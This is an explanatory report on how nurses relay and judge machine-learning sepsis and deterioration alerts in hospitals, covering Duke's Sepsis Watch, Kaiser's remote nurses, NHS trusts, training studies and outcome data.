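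Physicians also complained about errors. One recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call, and said that many false alerts were for conditions such as a flare-up of chronic lung disease. Several wanted to hear about patients whose sepsis they had missed and the software had caught. In fieldwork before the launch, Elish (*The Stakes of Uncertainty*, 2018) found that the Sepsis Watch team expected this. Administrators wanted statistics, but frontline clinicians found individual cases more convincing because they could recognise a mistake they might have made themselves. The team did present successes and failures at faculty meetings, but these physicians evidently wanted more.

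Calling the attending also created extra work. In a busy emergency department, the attending, the resident (a physician in training) and the bedside nurse may each be in a different room, so the attending had to find the other two to pass on the message. Early on, some physicians asked the nurses who they were and whether the calls had something to do with lawsuits. They feared a malpractice claim if they declined to treat a patient who then developed sepsis.

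Physicians told Sandhu and colleagues that they preferred a phone call from a nurse to a pop-up alert. They were more likely to ignore pop-ups, whereas a call got their attention at once and caused less alarm fatigue. This can make calls more effective, but also more annoying. One physician compared the nurse to an air traffic controller who gathers the information and calls it out to the right people.

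Accounts differ on why some attendings thought the calls unnecessary. Hao reports that many doctors did not see sepsis deaths as a problem at Duke and were busy with emergencies such as broken bones and severe mental illness. A physician in the Sandhu study gave almost the opposite reason, saying that emergency staff think about sepsis all the time and that the tool would be more useful elsewhere. Others suggested it for trainees or for community hospitals with fewer resources. Duke's figures from before the launch give some support to the view that emergency staff were alert to sepsis, since they took most blood cultures on time, though antibiotics were often late. Physicians may have been right that they could recognise sepsis but still have needed help getting it treated.

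*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found a similar attitude to routine work among three physicians and two advanced practice providers who were given a sepsis case. They were sceptical of AI for standard steps, such as the first fluids and the choice of antibiotic, and more open to it for harder decisions later in treatment. The researchers treat this sample of five as an illustration only.

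Nurses at Duke trusted the software more than physicians did, and thought it far better than the old NEWS alerts. Their reasons went beyond accuracy. The project team sent them data on the software's results, some had helped design it, and one had seen flagged patients later arrive in the cardiac intensive care unit. Profession alone may not explain the gap. In *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) interviewed nurses and prescribing clinicians about software that predicts deterioration. According to *Bridging the Gap*, a 2025 review, the study had 17 participants, and the two groups saw trust in largely the same way. At Duke, the nurses used the app and saw its results, while the physicians only got the phone calls.

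In response to the interviews, Duke changed the procedure so that nurses no longer had to phone about a patient if the physician had already started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis. This removed many of the least useful calls, but the nurse, working in another part of the hospital, now had to judge from the chart whether the physician had really ruled sepsis out.

### Skills and recruitment

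The nurses in the Sandhu study named good clinical judgement, knowledge of sepsis and critical care experience as the main requirements. They thought that a nurse unfamiliar with sepsis might rely too much on the software. They also stressed having the confidence to speak to attendings they might never have met. Computer skills mattered little because the app was about as easy to use as a phone.

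Interviewees disagreed about whether the job needed a rapid response nurse. One thought any nurse with a good general medicine background and some familiarity with sepsis could do it. This view has some merit for Sepsis Watch as Duke ran it, because the nurse read charts and made calls but did not examine anyone. The title of rapid response nurse also meant little to attendings who didn't know what these nurses did. But the view is weaker for the newer tool at Duke Raleigh, where the nurse may arrive at the bedside to find a patient who needs help immediately.

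Elish quotes a nurse who expected such tools to help newer nurses more than experienced ones. That may well be true for nurses who get prompts about their own patients. But an intermediary's job includes deciding when a prompt is wrong, and inexperience is a serious handicap in making that decision.

One nurse advised Duke to recruit people who wanted the work rather than force it on anyone. The nurse also wanted managers to treat the job as important and show staff the results. Several nurses enjoyed the detective work, and one preferred it to walking around the unit turning patients, cleaning and dealing with one small emergency after another. But the people Sandhu spoke to had volunteered to be interviewed, so Sandhu may not have heard from nurses who disliked the role.

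### Repair work

Madeleine Clare Elish, the anthropologist who observed the nurses for Duke's case study, followed Sepsis Watch for about two years. Sendak and colleagues report that the whole project included 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins published the results in 2020 as *Repairing Innovation*, a report for the research institute Data & Society. They argue that a new technology breaks existing relationships and routines, and that someone has to repair these before the technology can work. They call this repair work, and at Duke the rapid response nurses did most of it.

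The nurses' phone methods are examples of repair work. Data & Society describes nurses using what they knew about physicians' schedules and gauging physicians' moods by asking how they were. Elish and Watkins call part of this emotional labour, meaning the effort of managing one's own feelings and other people's as part of a job. The head nurses did another kind of repair work. Hao reports that they held informal pizza parties to build their colleagues' trust in Sepsis Watch.

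Elish and Watkins argue that organisations overlook such work because they credit the people who build the software for innovation. Royer (2020), who summarised *Repairing Innovation* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, adds that the arrangement may have saved physicians' time by giving nurses more to do, and that hospitals should pay properly for the new expertise. Hospitals also have a practical reason to notice this work, because methods known only to a few experienced nurses can be lost when those nurses leave. St Emlyn's, a British emergency medicine blog, describes the same risk in English hospitals, where a senior nurse who knows how to get things done when the system fails may leave for agency work. Dina Sarro, who helped lead Duke's response team when Sepsis Watch arrived, had moved to another health system by October 2020.

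Describing nurses' work as repair can also make fixing bad design look like their job. Careful phrasing may soothe a physician who is called about a patient they have already treated, but it is better not to make the call, and Duke eventually changed the rule. A hospital that praises its nurses for their tact should also ask how much of that tact a different procedure would make unnecessary.

Royer writes that Elish and Watkins wondered whether any improvement in care came from the nurses' calls, which kept sepsis in physicians' minds, rather than from the alerts. The Sandhu study gives some reason to think so, because one physician in it had become much more alert to sepsis, imagined the Sepsis Watch nurses "looking down on me" from upstairs, and waited for them to ring. Others said that even when they did not believe an alert, they watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner.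 If the calls made physicians more alert to sepsis, they could have helped patients whom the software never flagged. To separate the two explanations, Duke would have had to compare calls prompted by the model with calls prompted by something simpler, such as a list of patients with a fever and a fast pulse.

### Outreach nurses in English hospitals

English hospitals are a useful comparison because many have specialist nurses who can go to the ward in person. For *Views and uses of sepsis / deterioration digital alerts in NHS Trusts* (2024), Lazzarino, Borek and colleagues studied three NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals in England. Between November 2022 and July 2023 they interviewed 13 nurses and 9 consultants (the British equivalent of attendings) from emergency, intensive care, acute medical and outreach teams. They also observed emergency departments and shadowed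 staff at two of the trusts, in 12 sessions of two to four hours. The alerts came from scores and checklists simpler than Duke's model.

| Trust | Alert | Specialist team | Staff experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coloured icon based on NEWS2, the current version of NEWS, with no pop-up | Nurse-led outreach team, day and night | Staff acted on the alert, though some thought it led to unnecessary referrals |
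| 2 | Pop-up on the wards and icon in the emergency department, based on the trust's own sepsis checklist | Small sepsis team, office hours only | Some reported too many alerts, and emergency staff did not always know the sepsis team's role |
| 3 | Pop-up on the wards and icon in the emergency department, with different versions for prescribers and other staff | Nurse-led outreach team, day and night | Weekly meetings open to all ranks had helped staff to improve the alert |

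The second trust had a problem much like Duke's. Its sepsis team had two nurses, who had been in the job for only eight or nine months and seldom appeared in the emergency department or on the wards. They sometimes felt that colleagues saw them as interfering. But emergency staff wanted more help and a team that worked around the clock, which the trust was planning.

An outreach nurse at the same trust said that staff on some wards resisted help from a specialist team even when it came to the ward, because they assumed they would have noticed a deteriorating patient themselves. Attending physicians at Duke made a similar argument about sepsis. Staff in both places had good reason to be confident in most cases, but the alerts were meant for the cases where that confidence was misplaced.

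Junior staff had more use for the alert. Several interviewees said that it gave less experienced colleagues the confidence to investigate further and call someone senior. But one outreach nurse worried that juniors might become so fixated on the number that they forgot basic nursing skills. No junior doctors volunteered to speak to Lazzarino and colleagues during a period of strikes and heavy workloads, so these are mostly the views of senior staff on what helps their juniors.

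The first and third trusts both had outreach nurses day and night, and both seemed to make better use of their alerts. The nurses may explain this, but the first trust also had a simpler records system with hardly any pop-ups, and the third had spent years reducing its pop-ups and training its staff.

### Explaining a score that gives no reasons

Physicians at Duke sometimes asked the nurse why the software had flagged a patient who did not look septic. The nurse could not explain, because the software estimated risk without giving reasons. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," Sarro told WIRED in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* (2020). Before the launch, physicians had told Elish they worried that nurses would have to interpret the tool in ways their training had not covered.

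Some staff made up their own explanations of the software. Elish found a nurse who wrongly believed that it searched the record for keywords. That nurse might dismiss an alert about a patient whose notes never mention infection. A doctor told colleagues to trust the software because it was probably smarter than clinicians. This advice encourages automation bias, which means following a machine's output even when one's own evidence contradicts it. Sendak and colleagues found that clinicians may have trusted the model too much at first and became more discriminating with experience. According to the WIRED article, Duke revised its training and documentation after hearing from the nurses.

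Reading the chart gave nurses something to say about an alert, but the reasons they found there were their own. If the software marks a patient red and the nurse sees a high white cell count, the nurse can truthfully report the count, but the software may have responded to something else. A convincing detail can make a false alert sound better founded than it is. If the chart contains nothing suspicious, the nurse may doubt an alert that is correct but early. A nurse asked to explain an alert can answer honestly by saying that the software gives no reasons and then reporting what they found.

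Sendak and colleagues defend the use of a model that nobody can fully explain. They point out that physicians already rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work, and that the causes of sepsis are themselves poorly understood. They argue that careful testing and good working relationships can earn trust without an explanation. But the comparison with a laboratory test is only partly convincing. A physician orders a test to answer a particular question and gets a named quantity, such as the amount of lactate in the blood. Physicians may get a call from Sepsis Watch without having asked about sepsis, and the call doesn't identify which measurement is abnormal. Schwartz and colleagues also found that clinicians' trust depended partly on how well they felt they understood the software.

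Some evidence suggests that clinicians can work with a system like this if they keep control of the decision. In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) studied clinicians' experiences with TREWS, a machine-learning sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins University. They interviewed 20 clinicians, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and, as the title suggests, concluded that adoption depended on people and software working as a team.

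Duke also produced a one-page sheet called Model Facts, based on the label of a prescription drug. It described what the model predicts, how Duke had tested it and where staff should not use it, and included a warning that the model gives no rationale for a high score. The sheet can't help a nurse explain an individual alert, but a nurse who knows the model's record could help the physician judge how seriously to take the call by saying that about one in five patients with a red card goes on to meet the definition of sepsis.

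Alerts from simpler scores are easier for staff to check. An emergency consultant at one of the English trusts told Lazzarino and colleagues about opening the patient's observation chart after an alert to see which readings triggered it and whether they matched the patient's condition. A nurse on the phone could do the same for an alert based on a few vital signs.

### Waiting for more data

Sandhu and colleagues found that nurses at Duke felt uncomfortable judging a high-risk patient on very little information, and often waited for more results to appear in the record until they felt confident enough to phone. Patients who have just arrived have the least information in their charts, yet the model already predicted well within the first hour of a visit. Nurses were therefore most likely to wait when an early warning could help most.

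The model estimated the risk that a patient would meet the definition of sepsis within four hours. If the software marks a patient red at ten o'clock, and the nurse waits an hour for blood results and then cannot reach the attending for another hour, they don't speak until noon, when half of the four hours has gone. By then, a patient who deteriorates quickly may already have sepsis, even though the software gave its warning on time.

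The nurses had good reasons to wait before calling a physician. Most red cards were false alerts, physicians complained about calls that gave them no useful information, and a nurse with an empty chart could not say why the patient was at risk when asked. Another blood result might resolve the uncertainty and make the call unnecessary. Each delay could seem reasonable on its own, and nobody would notice the harm unless the hospital looked at the delays together.

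The harm caused by waiting is hard to measure from interviews. *Harnessing artificial intelligence in sepsis care* (2025), a review, cites research in which patients got antibiotics an average of 1.8 hours sooner if physicians reviewed and confirmed the sepsis alert within three hours. Some of that difference may be due to the patients' condition, since physicians probably confirm alerts fastest for people who are obviously ill and would be treated quickly anyway. Still, the time between an alert and a physician's decision seems worth recording.

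Sandhu and colleagues recommend addressing such delays through training or workflow changes. A hospital could limit how long a nurse may wait. Kaiser allows three hours for the response to an alert, although a sepsis bundle would need a much shorter limit. Nurses could also get missing information from the bedside instead of waiting for it to appear in the chart. Calling the bedside nurse for new vital signs takes a few minutes and doesn't interrupt the attending.

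As at UCHealth, the chart may also lag behind the care given. An outreach consultant told Lazzarino and colleagues about nursing notes that recorded antibiotics as given about an hour before the prescription was entered at 13:30 and the dose at 13:31. Staff had treated the patient first and done the paperwork afterwards. A nurse watching only the medication record during that hour would have seen an untreated patient, and might have phoned a physician to ask for antibiotics the patient had already received.

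### Deferring to the physician

When the nurse reached the attending, the attending might say the patient did not have sepsis. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that this settled the matter. "We're not here to contradict what they're already doing," the nurse said, adding that the physicians knew the patient, while the nurse was looking at a computer screen. Another nurse would have liked to push for antibiotics in some cases but thought it "wouldn't go down too well" with physicians who did not know the response team. This nurse believed it would be different if the team and the physicians worked side by side in the emergency department.

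There is a good case for deferring to the attending, who can see whether the patient is confused, sweating or short of breath. In *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a 2025 review of interviews and surveys, clinicians named such bedside cues as an advantage that nurses and physicians have over software. A nurse on the telephone lacks these cues too. Most red cards were false alarms, and the share of false alarms must be even higher among patients whom a competent physician has examined and judged free of sepsis. A nurse who disputed every refusal would usually be wrong, and attendings would soon stop listening, even when the nurse was right. Antibiotics also have side effects, so giving them to a patient who doesn't need them can do harm.

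One argument for giving nurses a way to challenge the attending is that the software is supposed to find patients before they look ill. One nurse complained that physicians would decline to treat because the vital signs were stable, when the purpose was to act before they became unstable. A healthy appearance is weaker evidence against a prediction about the next four hours than against a diagnosis of sepsis now. The nurse also can't be sure that the attending knows the patient well. In a teaching hospital, a resident may have done the examination, and the attending may be recalling a brief conversation about one of many patients. Another nurse described the role as a "second check". A nurse who always accepts the attending's judgement can't provide that check when the attending is wrong.

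How hard a nurse should press a physician depends largely on what they disagree about. If the attending has examined the patient and sees no sepsis, the nurse has little basis for insisting on treatment, but can ask what would change the attending's mind and check the chart again an hour later. Sepsis Watch's Monitoring list suited this because it kept patients with an undecided diagnosis in view. If the attending has ordered antibiotics and nobody has given them, the diagnosis isn't in dispute, and the nurse should keep calling until someone gives them. The hardest case is a patient who gets worse after the attending has decided against treatment. The nurse then has new evidence, and needs someone else to call if the attending still won't reconsider.

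Nurses may not call for help even when they have a formal right to do so. *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf* (Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues, 2025), a study of nurses on Canadian medical wards, reports that late calls by ward nurses remain one reason patients deteriorate despite having a rapid response team available. The fear of raising a false alarm applies at least as much to a nurse whose information comes from software that is usually wrong.

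One paediatric intensive care unit made the discussion routine, so the nurse did not have to ask for it. In *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* (2024), an automatic alert prompted the bedside nurse to complete a second screen. A score of 4 or more meant the nurse was concerned about sepsis, and it triggered a huddle, a short team meeting at the bedside. In the first of two groups of patients, 895 alerts led to 503 completed screens, of which 40 reached the threshold. In the second, 925 alerts led to 532 completed screens, of which 12 reached it. The nurses' screening thus avoided many huddles, though the figures don't show whether any of the children they screened out had sepsis. In both groups, nurses did not complete the screen for more than 40% of alerts.

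Of the 92 nurses who answered a survey about the process, 73% said the huddle addressed the bedside nurse's concerns. A hospital with a remote or roving nurse could use a similar huddle, for example by having the attending and the bedside nurse see the patient together whenever the remote or roving nurse is still worried after the first call. The hospital would have to decide in advance who takes part when the emergency department is full, because that is when the attending is most likely to have said no in a hurry.

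## Hiring requirements and training studies

Duke's hospital made running Sepsis Watch part of its rapid response nurses' existing job, and whoever was on shift took the tablet. Kaiser Permanente and UCHealth instead created separate remote posts and looked for nurses with intensive care experience.

### How hospitals choose staff

A hospital that assigns the alerts to staff in an existing job can start quickly and already knows their skills. According to Sendak and colleagues, all of Duke's rapid response nurses worked in critical care and were familiar with sepsis. But much of the work turned out to be persuading emergency physicians by phone, a skill Duke had not hired them for.

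Hospitals sometimes choose who receives alerts for reasons that have little to do with clinical skill. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes an emergency department that sent its sepsis alerts to nurses because they open patients' charts often. The alert appeared only in an open chart, and a physician with 15 to 20 patients might not have the right one open.

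Ochsner Health, a large American health system, wanted to avoid creating a new role. *Alert to Action* describes Ochsner's sepsis tools, which take nurses and physicians through a screening form with a checklist and a timer. It argues that hospitals can use these tools without extra staff or intensive training. A well-designed form needs less explaining, but a nurse who has to phone a physician in another department still has to learn how to make the call.

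Kaiser Permanente had much higher requirements. Its *New Knowledge, Innovations, & Improvements* (2018) describes its remote nurses as critical care nurses with a master's degree or higher, which a US nursing licence does not require. Elizabeth Scruth, one of the remote nurses, thought clinical background and "analytical inquiry" mattered most. She said the nurse needed great communication skills and had to read a chart as the bedside nurse, the rapid response nurse and the physician would each see it. The programme covered only six hospitals then, and it is unclear whether Kaiser kept the degree requirement as it expanded to 21. It was still recruiting critical care nurses for remote work in February 2025, when it advertised *Virtual Hub, Critical Care Nurse, night, 36 hour* in Pleasanton, California, though that nurse may have supported intensive care units rather than reviewed ward alerts.

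Kaiser also values intensive care experience in the nurses who respond at the hospital. In *A model of excellence*, it attributes its Antioch hospital's six consecutive years at the top of the programme's rankings to the clinical skill of the intensive care nurses there. But rapid response nurses at the other hospitals also have critical care skills, so the ranking can't show that this experience put Antioch first.

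*UCHealth's virtual health center* (Goldberg, Kao and colleagues, 2024) recommends employing intensive care nurses because they can interpret many kinds of clinical data and share what they find with staff at the hospital. UCHealth's job adverts set lower minimums. *Travel RN Virtual ICU Health Center Nights*, an undated advert for temporary registered nurses (RNs), required one year's experience in an unspecified field. Another undated advert, *RN Virtual ICU*, required six months in intensive care or progressive care, which is a level below intensive care, or completion of a UCHealth fellowship. *RN Acute Care Virtual Quality Support*, posted in October 2025, required six months of nursing. That nurse would have to share "algorithmic interventions" with ward nurses, supervisors and physicians, but the job belongs to a quality team that UCHealth's *What is the Virtual Health Center?* lists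 separately from sepsis surveillance.

| Post | Experience | Life support certificate | Connection with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser remote nurse, 2018 report | Critical care, with a master's degree or higher | Not stated | Reviews Advance Alert Monitor alerts |
| UCHealth temporary nurse, undated | One year, field not stated | Basic and advanced | Sepsis alerts are among the duties |
| UCHealth virtual intensive care nurse, undated | Six months in intensive or progressive care, or a fellowship | Basic and advanced | Depends on the assignment |
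| UCHealth quality support nurse, 2025 | Six months of nursing | Basic | Passes on software-based recommendations about quality of care |

The nurses UCHealth hires may have far more experience than these minimums require. However, Goldberg and colleagues report that the centre still struggles to recruit and keep staff because qualified people are scarce. A hospital that can't fill its posts has a reason to hire closer to the minimum. The temporary posts also lasted only 13 weeks, with an option to extend. Duke's nurses needed time to build working relationships with physicians in one emergency department, and a temporary nurse at UCHealth would have to do so across a dozen hospitals.

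Remote nurses get a lot of practice. Amy Hassell, a nursing leader at the centre, told UCHealth's own news site that its staff get "really good" at finding sepsis. A bedside nurse may care for a patient with sepsis every month or two, while the centre sees several sepsis alerts an hour. But most alerts are not cases of sepsis, and nurses improve only by finding out which ones were right. Goldberg and colleagues write that the centre told local teams about every case, reviewed its accuracy and timing, and followed it up. If it reviewed only the cases its nurses had raised, they would learn about their false alarms but not about patients with sepsis whose alerts they had dismissed.

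Hospitals could also ask for volunteers, as one of Duke's nurses advised. Sandhu and colleagues agreed that strong interest in the programme should be a criterion. However, a small response team may not have enough volunteers to cover the rota. Two 12-hour shifts a day make 14 a week, so if each nurse works three, a hospital needs at least five volunteers, and more to cover holidays and sickness.

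### Duke's training programme

Duke began preparing its trainers before the launch. For three months the software ran on live patient data without anyone using it to direct care. The first four people with access were clinical experts who had helped design it, and Sendak and colleagues explain that this experience made them better able to train others. Two rapid response nurses commented on the training materials, which clinical nurse educators helped write and put on the hospital's internal website.

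The rapid response nurses then trained in person. The trainers first explained why sepsis care in the emergency department needed to improve, and went over the diagnostic criteria and treatment. Even experienced nurses could benefit from this, because several definitions of sepsis exist and Sepsis Watch applied only one. The trainers then demonstrated the whole workflow on a test version of the app with made-up patient data, and the nurses went through the steps themselves and asked questions. The session ended with a discussion of who was responsible for what and where to get help.

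The training exercise used made-up patients, so nurses could put someone on the wrong list without harming anyone. As Sendak and colleagues describe it, nurses could practise moving a card to the Treatment list in the app, but not phoning the attending they would first have to persuade. The nurses later told Sandhu that they worked out how to prepare for the calls and group them once the programme was running.

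Training continued on the wards, where members of the innovation team held one-to-one sessions with nurses during their shifts in the first two weeks. These sessions can help with situations that a classroom exercise leaves out, such as an attending who doesn't answer the phone. Duke also started with a small group of nurses so it could give each of them individual attention and hear about problems early.

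Emergency physicians got much less preparation. The team spoke at faculty meetings and sent emails, and the department's medical director told physicians to expect calls from noon on the first day. Many were still unaware of the programme in its first few weeks, so the department's medical and nursing directors had to send more information. One physician told Sandhu that at first it wasn't clear what it meant to put a patient on the sepsis protocol, keep watching or rule sepsis out. Over time the nurses learned to guide physicians to an answer during the calls, in effect training them.

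Duke showed both groups the model's overall performance compared with other methods, and charts of individual patients in whom it had detected sepsis hours before clinicians did. But Duke never used the term "artificial intelligence" in its presentations or messages, and described Sepsis Watch as a tool to support nurses and physicians. This may have kept attention on patient care, but nurses and physicians still told Sandhu that they lacked the knowledge to judge whether the model was valid.

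### The Model Facts sheet

Duke created its one-page Model Facts sheet so that clinicians would know when to use a model and when not to. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to a different model, which predicted at admission whether a patient would die in hospital. Its developers wanted staff to discuss the goals of care with high-risk patients and involve palliative care early. During planning, somebody asked whether the model could also help decide who went to intensive care.

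An accurate risk score can be dangerous when staff use it for the wrong decision. One model built to predict deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. They were less likely to die because hospitals had sent them to intensive care. If a hospital had used the model to choose patients for less intensive treatment, it might have denied people with asthma the care that was keeping them alive.

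The Sepsis Watch sheet says that staff may use the score to identify patients who need further assessment, but should not use it to diagnose sepsis or direct treatment. They also should not use it in intensive care without further evaluation, because Duke had not trained or tested the model on patients there.

Another warning on the sheet is that the model's accuracy for repeat episodes of sepsis needed more study. Duke had trained it to find a patient's first episode during a hospital stay. If a patient recovers from sepsis on Monday and gets a low score on Friday, a nurse who has read the sheet knows not to take much reassurance from the score and would rely on the patient's condition and vital signs instead.

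The sheet also tells hospitals to stop using the model if clinical staff raise concerns about its use, or its performance declines because the data or the patients have changed. This gives a nurse good reason to report a run of strange alerts. A hospital would still have to decide who reviews such reports and how serious a concern must be before it turns the model off.

Some of the sheet's content is less useful to a nurse judging an alert. The version in *The Human Body is a Black Box* gives the model's area under the curve (AUC) as 0.882 on past admissions and 0.943 on later emergency visits. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. The nurse can't tell from it how likely a particular alert is to be right, which depends on how common sepsis is. Sendak and colleagues make the same criticism of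 the AUC, and the label in their paper also includes positive predictive value.

Duke's innovation institute later produced Model Facts labels for its other machine-learning projects, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*. When Sendak and colleagues proposed the label in 2020, they wrote that it still needed rigorous testing and that hospitals should not adopt it immediately. They compared it with Drug Facts boxes, short summaries of a medicine's benefits and harms, which researchers had already tested in several randomised trials. In a similar trial of Model Facts, researchers could give the label to half of a group of nurses, show all the nurses a mix of alerts, and count how often each half relied on a score in a situation the label warns against.

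The nurse also needs the sheet at hand. Sendak and colleagues left open whether it should be in the patient record, in the app or on a website. They also asked how it could reach someone who gets a text message and may not realise that a model produced the message. The same question applies to Duke's newer deterioration tool, which sends pages.

### Structured phone calls

Handover training often uses a format called SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). The caller starts with the reason for the call and ends with a request, so the listener doesn't have to work out from a long history what the caller wants. A nurse could use SBAR to report an alert from Sepsis Watch.

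| Part | What the nurse covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Who the patient is and why the nurse is calling now | "I'm calling about Mrs Reed in room 12. Sepsis Watch put her at high risk ten minutes ago." |
| Background | Relevant history and treatment so far | "She's 71 and came in this morning with a cough. She hasn't had antibiotics or a lactate test." |
| Assessment | What worries the nurse, and how much the nurse knows | "Her breathing rate has gone from 18 to 26 in two hours. I'm concerned about infection, but I've only seen her chart." |
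| Recommendation | What the nurse wants done, and how soon | "Could you see her in the next 15 minutes and decide whether she needs blood cultures and a lactate test?" |

The nurse in this invented example makes a clear request without diagnosing sepsis, a step Duke's rules did not allow. The assessment also gives the physician a reason for concern besides the score. The nurse admits not having seen the patient, so the physician knows how much to rely on the assessment.

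The real call that a Duke nurse described to Sandhu had some of the same parts, but it ended with the question of whether the physician was thinking of sepsis. That question is tactful, but a busy physician can simply answer no. A request to see the patient within 15 minutes is harder to dismiss, and if the physician refuses, both people on the call know exactly what was refused.

The format can't make up for missing information. A nurse who knows only that the card is red has nothing to put under assessment. A nurse may also delay an urgent call to fill in all four parts. If a patient is visibly struggling to breathe, the nurse can give the location, ask for help and supply the history later.

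Duke's experience can't show whether SBAR improves calls about alerts, because its nurses developed their own methods and neither Sendak nor Sandhu compared these with a standard format. A hospital could test SBAR by training some nurses in it and measuring whether physicians see patients sooner after an alert than they do when other nurses call. Asking nurses to name SBAR's four parts after a class would test only whether they remember them.

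### What training studies measure

Researchers can test whether training improves staff's knowledge or confidence, whether it changes what they do, and whether patients fare better. Knowledge and confidence are the easiest to measure because a questionnaire is enough, but they are weak evidence of better care. A nurse may know when to call for help and still be too busy or intimidated to do it.

Geisler and colleagues measured confidence and learning in a Danish pilot. Each weekday morning from December 2018 to May 2019, ward managers named patients they were worried about. An intensive care nurse then went to the ward, examined the patient with the ward nurse, and explained and demonstrated any treatment. The visits covered 100 patients, and the lessons were mostly about breathing support, procedures, medicines and getting patients moving.

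Ward nurses completed 61 surveys afterwards. In 55, they said they had learned something and felt more confident in caring for the patient. But the paper reports that 13 nurses thought they had learned nothing. These counts add up to 68, not 61, so they can't both be right unless some nurses gave both answers. Some of the 13 said they already knew what to do, and others had been unable to take part in the teaching.

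The intensive care nurses handed out the surveys themselves, which may have encouraged polite answers, although the forms were anonymous. Geisler and colleagues did not check whether ward nurses later called for help sooner, and they had no comparison wards. The pilot reasonably supports teaching at the bedside, where the lesson concerns a patient the nurse is already worried about. A rapid response nurse who visits a patient after an alert could teach in the same way, but a remote nurse would find it harder.

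*Nursing Training for Early Clinical Deterioration Risk Assessment* (Lourenço, Meszaros and colleagues, 2023) is the protocol for a study in Brazil that would have tested knowledge more formally. The researchers planned to recruit 50 ward nurses at a university hospital and teach them to use the NEWS2 score. Each nurse would attend a single one-hour session to sign a consent form, take a test, have the training, take the test again and evaluate the session. The test included four hypothetical patients. The researchers also planned to compare how accurately nurses filled in NEWS2 before and after the training.

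The protocol would count any increase in the test score as a sign that the training worked. That is a low standard, because people often do better on a test the second time, particularly within the same hour. The study had no untrained group that could reveal this effect, because the researchers thought it unfeasible to train only some of the hospital's nurses. They could have trained nurses on half of the wards first and the rest a few months later, and compared how promptly the two groups called for help during those months.

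Simulation can bring a test closer to real behaviour. Nurses practise on a mannequin, an actor or a made-up case, and an observer can record whether they notice the deterioration and how soon they call for help. Geisler and colleagues cite research in which simulation helped nurses apply what they had learned and identify deteriorating patients. But someone who acts promptly in a simulation may hesitate on a night shift with several other patients to look after. For a nurse who handles alerts, a useful simulation would include an incomplete chart, a score with no explanation and a colleague playing a hurried attending.

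None of the accounts from Duke, Kaiser or UCHealth reports a comparison between nurses trained for this role and untrained ones. Duke planned to compare how often staff completed the sepsis bundle before and after the launch of Sepsis Watch. It decided against a randomised trial partly because the small group of nurses it had trained intensively might have applied what they had learned to patients in the comparison group too. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the training from that of the software or the phone calls.

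### Teaching nurses when to distrust an alert

Most of the training in these programmes covered how to use the software. The same was true outside sepsis care, at a hospital that introduced cameras to warn nurses automatically when a patient might fall. *Nurses' Experience Implementing an Automated Video Monitoring System* describes introductory sessions in October 2020 for groups of three to six nurses, a few weeks before the alerts began. The main aims were to teach nurses which patients qualified and how to use the system, and to encourage them to adopt it. Encouraging adoption makes sense if nurses are reluctant, but it doesn't teach them to recognise a bad alert.

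*Nurses' experiences with inhospital continuous monitoring of vital signs in general wards*, a 2025 review of nine interview-based and similar studies, found that nurses considered training and coaching important when a hospital introduced a continuous monitoring system. The review covered nurses' experiences, so it can't show which kind of training makes them better at judging alerts.

Sandhu and colleagues recommended that nursing and medical schools teach the basics of machine learning and that hospitals train their existing staff. They also argued that clinicians should stay somewhat sceptical, because it is possible to trust a tool too much. General knowledge of machine learning might help a nurse understand why a model can give a high score without a reason. But to judge a particular alert, the nurse needs to know how that model performs and where it tends to go wrong. For example,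 a Duke physician noticed false alerts for flare-ups of chronic lung disease.

Practice cases could teach this if they included enough of the model's mistakes. At Duke, about one red card in five was correct, so a realistic set of 100 red cards would contain about 20 correct alerts and 80 false ones. Duke showed its staff charts of patients for whom the model had outperformed the clinicians, which could make the model seem much more accurate than it was. Trainers could add cases the model had missed, so that nurses also learned not to rely on a low score.

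In such an exercise, a nurse who dismissed all 100 red cards would be right 80% of the time but would miss every patient with sepsis. A nurse who escalated all of them would miss nobody but would make 80 unnecessary calls. Trainers therefore need to count missed patients and unnecessary calls separately, and see whether training reduces one without increasing the other. For example, nurses who became more sceptical after training might make 50 unnecessary calls instead of 80, but miss five patients instead of none.

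## Patient outcomes with and without the response programmes

Kaiser Permanente, RWJBarnabas, Stanford and Mount Sinai have compared patients whose alerts led to a response with patients who had no such response. None of these studies assigned patients at random, so the results may be confounded by other differences between the groups that affected their chance of dying. For example, a hospital that introduces alerts in the same year it opens more intensive care beds can't tell from its death rate which change helped.

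### Kaiser's introduction at 19 hospitals

Kaiser introduced its Advance Alert Monitor at 19 hospitals, one or a few at a time, between August 2016 and January 2019, and the hospitals still waiting provided a comparison group. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar and colleagues (2020) used stored records to identify when each ward patient first crossed the alert threshold. If the programme was running at that hospital, a remote nurse reviewed the alert and contacted the rapid response nurse; otherwise, nobody saw an alert and the patient received usual care. The programme group had 15,487 hospital stays and the comparison group had 28,462, including a full year of stays from before the first launch.

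In the programme, 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of crossing the threshold, compared with 20.4% of the others. A smaller share went to intensive care (17.7% against 20.9%), and survivors went home sooner (after 6.5 days on average, against 7.2). Escobar and colleagues adjusted for age, diagnosis, severity of illness, other diseases and the general trend over time. The adjusted relative risk of death was 0.84, so patients in the programme were 16% less likely to die. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well, ran from 0.78 to 0.90. They estimated that the programme avoided three deaths for every 1,000 ward patients, including those who never had an alert.

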